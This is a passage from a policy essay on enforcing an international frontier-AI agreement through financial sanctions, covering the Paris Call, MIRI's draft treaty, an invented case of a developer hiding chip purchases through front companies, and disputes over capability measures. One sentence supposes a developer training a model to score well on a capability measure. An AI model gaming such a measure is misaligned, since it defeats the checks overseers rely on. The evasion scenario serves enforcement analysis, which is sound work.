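The Dutch government met similar pressure over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 it issued an order allowing it to block Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that the chief executive was moving production elsewhere. Four days later China stopped Nexperia's Chinese factory from exporting certain parts, which threatened European carmakers. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November, citing progress in talks with China. But a Dutch court had separately removed Wingtech's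 control of Nexperia and did not restore it. Wingtech is now suing in China for about $1.2 billion.

These controls work because a factory cannot quickly replace a missing magnet or chip. A new refinery takes years to build, and investors have little reason to pay for one while Chinese supplies are cheap. But each use of the controls gives customers a reason to invest in alternatives, just as sanctions encourage alternatives to the dollar. After China restricted supplies to Japan in 2010, Japan cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 to 60 percent over more than a decade. In July 2025, the US Defense Department bought a stake in an American rare earth producer and guaranteed it a minimum price for its products.

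### China's payment system

China has much less power over payments. In 2015 it opened the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which settles yuan payments between Chinese and foreign banks. A refinery in Shandong can pay an Iranian seller's agent in yuan without involving a bank in New York. According to Fortune, such transactions are less visible to American officials.

CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, or roughly $24 trillion. CHIPS, the main private network for large dollar payments in New York, handles that much in about three weeks. Many banks that use CIPS still send payment instructions over SWIFT.

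Even a separate payment network would not protect large banks from the US Treasury's threats of sanctions, which had already led many Chinese banks to refuse yuan payments from Russia. CIPS, China's system for cross-border yuan payments, is most useful to small banks with no American business. It gives China little power to punish others, since most foreign banks could do without yuan more easily than without dollars. That could change if China relaxed its limits on moving money abroad and more companies began to save and borrow in yuan.

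For now, China's control over goods may protect its banks better than CIPS does. China buys 80 to 90 percent of Iran's exported oil. When the Treasury launched its Iran campaign in August 2026, Beijing warned that it would retaliate if a major expansion of the sanctions included Chinese companies, according to *China warns of retaliation against Washington's Iran sanctions* (China Economic Review, 2026). Edgard Kagan, a former US ambassador quoted in *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge* (Tang and Amiri, 2026), expected China to do as little as it could without openly confronting the United States. The United States has been cautious about large Chinese banks partly because of Trump's coming summit with Xi, but after 2025 the Treasury also had to expect that China might respond to sanctions on them by withholding magnets.

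## What enforcing an AI agreement through finance would require

The United States, Britain, the EU and China can all punish foreign companies to some degree, but no international agreement yet sets a binding limit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). The closest is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Its text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to building ways to shut their models down and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. It also commits them to supporting independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

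The declaration sets no common risk limits, deadlines or penalties. An enforcer could hardly freeze a company's money for breaking it, because developers can largely decide what testing is appropriate. The Dutch government's page lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions.

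Bessent has also been handling AI talks with China. In September he proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In November he said they were setting up a direct channel for these alerts and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026). Neither step limits what AI systems anyone may build. Giving one official responsibility for both sanctions and AI talks might help the two governments write an agreement. It might also tempt a President to drop an AI penalty in exchange for a tariff concession, much as Trump rescued ZTE during trade talks.

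### Violators and non-members in the draft treaties

Governments have not drafted such limits, but researchers have. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" and believe that building it too early could lead to human extinction. They accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

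The draft agreement bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the Treasury's original rules banned investment in Chinese AI developers. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility. Unauthorised development that breaks these limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an enforcer would not have to prove the developer's intent.

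A government accused of a violation must reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A council can order an inspection, and the suspected country must then open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in urgent cases, governments are supposed to try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans first.

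The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead create a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. This council could rule against a great power, but great powers would have less reason to accept it.

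The MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, suggests inducements and pressure for countries that stay outside the agreement. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power. Those that did not would be unable to buy AI chips from members or sell them AI services, and might later face sanctions and sabotage. The team cites Iran and North Korea as precedents, but both are discouraging. Iran's enrichment programme grew while foreign banks were leaving the country, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

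### Ten functions

Neither draft explains who would trace the money, list the violator or warn the banks. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' version has seven divisions, for work such as tracking chips and checking how owners use them, but none for financial investigation. The experience of OFAC and the UN committees suggests ten functions that somebody would have to perform, though neither draft contains this list.

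An enforcer would need to define violations in a way that lets investigators prove them. A training limit of 10²⁴ operations is precise, but the evidence of a breach is inside the data centre. Undeclared purchases and transfers of chips leave invoices and bank records, and they happen before training starts. Other governments would also need to trust the finding that a violation occurred. Russia and China reject the restored UN sanctions on Iran, and neither makes its banks apply them.

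Investigators would need payment data, but the agreement that gives the Treasury access to SWIFT messages lets it search them only to counter terrorism. They would also need security clearances and enough technical knowledge to tell an order for ordinary office servers from an order for part of a training cluster. OFAC has struggled to fill even its existing posts.

The enforcer would publish a list of violators, with a rule covering companies connected to them. OFAC's 50 percent rule would be a weak model, because a developer could own 49 percent of a data centre and control it by contract. The British and European control test would cover more of these arrangements but create more work for banks. The enforcer would also need to license some transactions. A forbidden cluster might share a building with computers that serve hospitals, and the firm hired to dismantle the cluster would need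 permission to be paid.

Banks will not recognise a suspicious chip purchase unless officials visit them and explain what to look for, as Levey did with Iran's front companies. They also need to fear a penalty for ignoring the advice. Economists would have to estimate who else a listing would hurt, ideally before it took effect. Blocking a cloud provider could harm customers who had done nothing wrong, much as listing Rusal disrupted the aluminium market.

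Finally, a violator needs a way to get off the list. En+ won removal by changing its ownership and management. An AI developer might win removal by moving its chips to a monitored facility and admitting inspectors. Banks that resumed business with the developer would probably need legal protection.

### Three possible hosts

Governments could ask the US Treasury to perform these functions for all the parties, set up a UN sanctions committee with a panel of experts, or coordinate their own national offices. The ratings below are judgements based on how each kind of body has worked so far.

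| Function | US Treasury | UN committee and panel | National offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined violation | Needs a new order or statute, and could not easily cover American developers | One resolution binds every UN member | Each country must pass the same rule |
| Trusted finding | Weak outside the United States and its allies | Strong, if no member blocks it | Strong among members |
| Payment data | Best access of the three | Whatever governments choose to share | Each office sees reports from its own banks |
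| Cleared technical investigators | OFAC has investigators, but Commerce knows more about chips | A few experts with little access to secrets | More people, who may be unable to share secrets |
| List and ownership rule | Already exists | Countries apply ownership rules differently | Several lists and several rules |
| Licences | Experienced but often slow | The committee must approve | One payment may need several |
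| Outreach to banks | Twenty years of practice | Mostly left to governments | Each office covers its own banks |
| Penalties | Large fines and loss of dollar accounts | None of its own | Very uneven |
| Economic analysis | A small unit | Would need new staff | Members could share the work |
| Way off the list | Petitions and courts, but no lasting guarantee | Usually needs the committee's consent | Separate procedure in each country |

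The Treasury is the only host that already performs most of the functions, but it answers to the President, and a later President could drop the programme. Its main statute is meant for threats from abroad and is poorly suited to punishing an American laboratory. Congress could require the Treasury to list any company that the treaty's technical body found in violation. Other parties to the treaty might trust such a law more than an executive order, although Congress could repeal it.

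A UN committee would have the widest legal authority but would be the least able to use it. Russia ended the North Korea panel with its veto, and Russia and China have kept the restored Iran committee from working. An AI committee would probably be blocked in similar ways whenever a permanent member wanted to protect the accused.

National offices could start without waiting for the Security Council, as the eleven governments that monitor North Korea did. They would need the United States among them to threaten banks with the loss of dollar accounts. They would also have to narrow the gap between OFAC's fines and Britain's, or violators would use the more lenient country.

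The most workable arrangement is probably for an international technical body to decide whether a violation has occurred, and for national offices, including OFAC, to promise in advance to list the violator within a fixed number of days. Companies could not then dismiss the decision as American policy, and the technical body would not have to build a sanctions office. A member that depended on the violator for trade would still find the promise hard to keep.

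### An undeclared data centre

In an invented case, such an arrangement is in force with Scher and colleagues' limits, and a developer in a member country secretly wants to train a forbidden model. The developer needs the computing power of 2,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $62.5 million at 2025 prices. Trading companies in Dubai, Singapore and Turkey each buy a third of the servers from the same dealer and ship them to a disused cold store that already has cooling equipment and a strong electricity supply.

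The enforcer first learns of this when a bank in New York files a suspicious activity report. The Dubai company has always traded textiles, but it has just paid a server dealer almost $21 million. An analyst looks for the dealer's other large customers and finds the companies in Singapore and Turkey. All three companies received money from the same account abroad a day or two before they paid the dealer.

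The analyst can also estimate the project's size from the payments. At about $31,000 a chip, $62.5 million buys about 2,000 chips, 125 times what anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. The analyst gets the serial numbers from the dealer and asks the technical body to check them. Under the treaty text on the book's website, governments must register their large clusters, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. Nobody gave notice for these chips, so there is already a violation, even if nobody has switched the servers on.

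Payments for freight and insurance then lead to the cold store. Other methods might have missed it. Scher and colleagues list eleven ways of finding and consolidating chips, from sales records to whistleblowers, but not bank records. They rate satellite images as very useful for clusters of 10,000 chips but only somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, and they do not rely on electricity monitoring for the smaller size. Two thousand H100s use about 1.4 megawatts before cooling, which might not look unusual at a cold store. Financial records would therefore probably add the most for clusters too small to stand out in satellite images but expensive enough to need large payments.

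The bank records cannot show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would have to find out whether the developer was training a new model or only running an old one. The records would also not show chips that the developer owned before the agreement, servers paid for in cash, or computing power rented under a vague invoice for "cloud services". If the developer had used 60 companies that normally dealt in computers, and each had spent about $1 million, perhaps no bank would have reported anything.

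Timing is the greater difficulty. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 2,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about six days at full speed, or about twelve days at half speed, which is more realistic.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Bank files its report | Usually up to 30 days after it becomes suspicious |
| Accused government explains itself and opens the site | About six days, plus the council's deliberations |
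| Investigator prepares the evidence for a listing | 3 to 31 months in the OFAC drug cases that GAO reviewed, where the whole process took 6 to 38 months |
| Banks freeze the accounts | Hours or days after the listing |
| Developer completes the forbidden run | 6 to 12 days after the chips are working |

Preparing the evidence would be the slowest step if the enforcer worked as OFAC does. The enforcer would have to show that the three companies knew, or should have known, whom they were buying for, and their lawyers would say that they were ordinary resellers. A two-member council could take even longer to agree on the finding, or might never agree.

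The enforcer could save time by blocking the payments while it investigated, as OFAC may under the USA PATRIOT Act. But if it stopped only the Turkish company's order, the developer would still have about 1,330 chips, enough to finish the run in nine days at full speed instead of six. To prevent the training, the enforcer would have to stop most of the purchases before delivery or get inspectors into the cold store. Once the model was trained, sanctions would not delete it, but they could punish the dealer and the trading companies, which might make the next developer's purchases harder.

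### If the violator is the United States or China

The United States and China are the countries best able to build AI systems that an agreement would forbid, and they are also the hardest to punish financially. No other government can cut an American company off from dollars. The United States could threaten a Chinese developer's bank, but it has avoided sanctioning large Chinese banks even over Iran, and China could respond by withholding rare earths.

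Scher and colleagues rely on other safeguards between the two governments. Each would run its own verification programme, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. They also mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its large clusters, or new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their approval. These controls would act faster than any bank, but they would require each government to let its main rival disable valuable equipment, and nobody has yet shown that they could withstand tampering by a state.

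Financial enforcement seems better suited to third countries and private companies. If the United States and China both took part, a smuggler in another country could lose access to both dollars and Chinese suppliers, a threat neither government could make alone. Each government could also agree to prosecute its own companies for helping a foreign violator. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to handle the worst case, a secret project run by one of the two governments.

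### States that need little foreign money

A government can pay its engineers in its own currency, get electricity from a state company and put a data centre on a military base, all without using a foreign bank. North Korea has financed much larger programmes under sanctions, partly by stealing cryptocurrency.

Such a government would still need chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that American companies design most of them, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A country outside this supply chain has to buy through intermediaries, who usually want money they can spend abroad. Export controls would be the main tool here, and financial investigators would help find the sellers.

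This reply is weaker for China, which is developing its own chips, and for any country with a stockpile. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Even the lower figure is 50 times what the developer in the example needed. The MIRI team expects stocks outside the agreement to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but that would take years, and a forbidden training run might take days.

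### Slow penalties and fast progress

Nine years passed between Levey's first visits to foreign banks and the nuclear agreement with Iran. AI is changing much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, with length defined as the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tests, which are mostly software tasks. At that pace, the length more than triples in six months, which is how long OFAC took to complete the whole process in its fastest drug case, and grows about tenfold in a year.

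The comparison somewhat overstates the problem. METR's trend describes companies that compete openly and spend enormous sums on computing power. A hidden project with 2,000 chips would probably progress more slowly, especially if the agreement had also stopped the publication of research it could copy. An enforcer could also prepare by keeping files on server dealers and known smugglers, and the parties could agree in advance on penalties that take effect unless they vote to stop them. But even the 30-day snapback procedure for Iran would take longer than the training run in the example.

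Some researchers would therefore build compliance into the AI systems themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents designed to follow instructions unless doing so would break a chosen treaty. An agent handling a ministry's purchasing might refuse to order chips through a front company, which would prevent the violation without sanctions. But a government that planned to cheat could use a different agent. The other parties would still have to check which systems it was running, and this is the kind of intrusive monitoring the proposal is meant to reduce.

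### Disputed measures

Sanctions also need a test that banks, courts and other governments can apply, but AI companies disagree about how to measure what their models can do. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, but he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with others on the problem.

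Both companies were discussing voluntary cooperation. A developer that could lose its bank accounts would have far more reason to dispute the measure, or to train a model to score well on it.

Computing operations are easier to count, but a fixed limit becomes less meaningful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would once have needed nine times as many. This is partly why they want to restrict research.

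Financial penalties would probably work best if they depended on simpler facts, such as an undeclared shipment of chips or a refusal to admit inspectors. Thresholds would still help determine what people had to declare. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change some thresholds immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous. A company might then be in violation because of chips it had bought legally the week before. It would need time, and probably a licence, to declare or move them before banks froze its money.
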